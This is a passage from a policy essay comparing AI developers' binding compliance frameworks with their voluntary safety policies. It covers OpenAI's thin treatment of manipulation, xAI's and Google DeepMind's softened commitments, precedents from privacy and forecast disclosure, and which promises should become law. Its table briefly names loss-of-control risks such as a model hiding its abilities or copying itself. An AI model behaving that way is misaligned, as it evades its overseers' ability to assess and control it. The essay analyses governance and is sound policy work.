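But OpenAI wrote much less about manipulation than about the other risks. It describes three tiers of capability each for cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control. For manipulation, it gives no tiers and writes only a paragraph, in which it calls its approach "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. Because of the law, OpenAI again covers a subject it had dropped from its voluntary policy, but without the levels that policy once included.

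OpenAI explains that this area is new and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is partly persuasive, because an influence campaign depends on how thousands of accounts use a model, which a laboratory test can't easily reproduce. But such monitoring doesn't help a company decide whether to release the model.

OpenAI also has a legal reason for caution. It uses the same document to comply with California's SB 53, which doesn't require its framework to cover manipulation. A firm manipulation threshold written to satisfy the EU might therefore expose OpenAI to a penalty in California. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that this influenced the wording. The fuller version it gives the AI Office may also contain more than the public summary.

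Compared on the same subjects, neither kind of document is consistently stricter.

| Subject | Compliance framework | Voluntary policy | Which goes further |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, manipulation | Listed, without tiers | Removed in April 2025 | Compliance framework |
| OpenAI, loss of control | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | Separate categories, such as a model hiding its abilities or copying itself | Neither clearly |
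| OpenAI, outside tests of safeguards | "May" seek them | Will seek them if it thinks they are needed and good ones are available | Voluntary policy, slightly |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Left out since version 3 | Compliance framework |
| Anthropic, the document as a whole | Less comprehensive in 2025, according to Stelling and colleagues | More comprehensive in 2025, but rewritten in version 3 | Unclear since version 3 |

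Anthropic has also added promises to its voluntary policy since SB 53 took effect. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why the company decided to go ahead. Williams and Freund write that no other frontier developer explains such decisions in a structured way. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. These additions suggest that legal exposure doesn't stop developers from making new promises.

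### Why did the promises get weaker?

Several companies weakened their frameworks while lawmakers were giving such documents legal force, so the timing fits the lawyer's advice. In its February 2025 draft, xAI said it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies. In the final version, from August, it changed this to "we may notify". It also dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. The EU's duties began to apply in August too.

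But xAI had another possible motive. The draft set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which the final version left out. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI may have rewritten the framework because of the law, because Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds, or for both reasons. It published no explanation that would show which.

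Google DeepMind also made its framework vaguer in September 2025. The previous version gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but the new one refers only to "historical rates". The new version also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors have already released. That change has more to do with competition than with the law.

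Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is the best evidence against fear of legal consequences as the main reason developers promise less. The company removed the promise from its voluntary policy, which it keeps separate from its compliance framework, and cited competition as the reason. If it had mainly feared regulators, it would have had more reason to trim the compliance framework. Legal risk may still have mattered, because a voluntary policy can count as a misleading statement to customers or investors, and a company is more likely to cite competition in public than legal risk.

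The Future of Life Institute found that five leading developers released fuller frameworks, either new or updated, as legal deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth". Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The reviewers could not tell what the companies would have written without the laws, and there are few other frontier developers to compare them with.

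### Privacy policies and profit forecasts

There is a longer record in older fields of what happens when a voluntary text acquires legal weight. After the FTC acted against GeoCities in 1998, more companies told visitors how they used personal data, even though a website without a privacy policy had no promise to break. In the FTC's surveys, the share of US commercial websites that disclosed anything about their use of personal data rose from 14% in 1998 to 88% in 2000.

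The policies were often thin, however. In 2000 only a fifth of the sites that collected personal data even partly followed all four principles the FTC looked for: telling users what the site collected, giving them a choice, letting them see their data and keeping it secure. The surveys show that enforcement didn't stop companies from making promises, but not that it caused the increase, because the threat of a privacy law may also have pushed companies to publish policies.

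The GDPR allows a closer comparison, because it prescribes much of what a privacy policy must contain. In 2020 Thomas Linden and colleagues compared 6,278 English-language policies before and after the GDPR took effect. The later versions were much longer, covered more of what companies did with data, and were on average more specific. But some covered more subjects in vaguer terms, much as OpenAI did with manipulation.

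Profit forecasts are closer to voluntary safety policies, because US companies don't have to publish them. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in 2001 that technology companies issued more forecasts after Congress made it harder, in 1995, to sue over ones that turned out wrong. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk reported in 2009 that companies sued by their shareholders tended to disclose less afterwards.

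These studies suggest that legal risk leads companies to write more about subjects the law requires them to cover and less about subjects it leaves optional. If AI developers behave the same way, their compliance frameworks will keep growing while their voluntary policies become more cautious. This prediction is based on other industries, and the evidence from AI is too recent to confirm it. The pattern also gives lawmakers a reason to list the subjects a framework must cover, as California does, because a developer could otherwise reduce its legal risk by leaving one out.

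### Which promises should become law?

The best reason to keep some commitments non-binding is that nobody yet knows how to measure many of the risks. Anthropic had to revise its thresholds when its tests turned out to be ambiguous, and a law that had fixed those tests in 2023 might have required the company to keep running them. Williams and Freund think it would be premature for the industry to settle on one approach. Companies can also use a voluntary policy to try something no law requires, as Anthropic did with its Risk Reports, and lawmakers can copy what works.

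Lawmakers often do little more than write existing practice into law. The state bills that passed mirror what the industry was already doing, while the most demanding ones failed, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. Such a law stops companies from doing less than they do now but doesn't make the leading ones do more.

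It can still prevent the two problems that have most damaged voluntary promises. One is competition. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But each wants rivals in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under verifiable terms, and none has promised to stop first. If they mean what they say, they will stop only under a rule that also binds their competitors, and a state law can't bind developers in China.

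The other problem is that developers can quietly withdraw their promises, which Anthropic gave as a reason for welcoming SB 53. xAI and Google DeepMind had softened their frameworks without a clear justification. SB 53 now requires developers to justify any material change to a compliance framework.

Developers now ask for more binding rules. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring frontier developers to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced them, and answer to a government agency with the authority to act on the results. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote for OpenAI that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI now backs some Californian bills that it had not endorsed before, citing the recent jump in capabilities. It also wants to build voluntary standards with other developers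 for monitoring AI models, as a complement to the law.

These statements are promises too, and a company can support regulation in general while opposing the bills that would burden it most. The Future of Life Institute advised both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their positions on legislation with their safety commitments. It collected its evidence before OpenAI's September announcement, so it could not consider the company's new position.

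Lehane also wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not make safe enough, "as required per our preparedness framework". OpenAI wrote that framework and can change it. Two months earlier, the reviewers had found that the company had weakened its promise to pause. If OpenAI regards stopping as a requirement, it should have little objection to a law that requires it to stop.

Some promises are much easier to turn into law than others. Duties to publish test results by the day of release and to announce changes before they take effect are easy to define and check. The first would have settled most of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro. A legal limit on how dangerous a model may be is harder to write, because developers still disagree about how to measure the danger, and a limit based on a poor test could reward companies for passing the test instead of making the model safer.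 Until the tests improve, lawmakers could let developers set those limits but require them to state each one precisely enough for an outsider to tell when a model has exceeded it.
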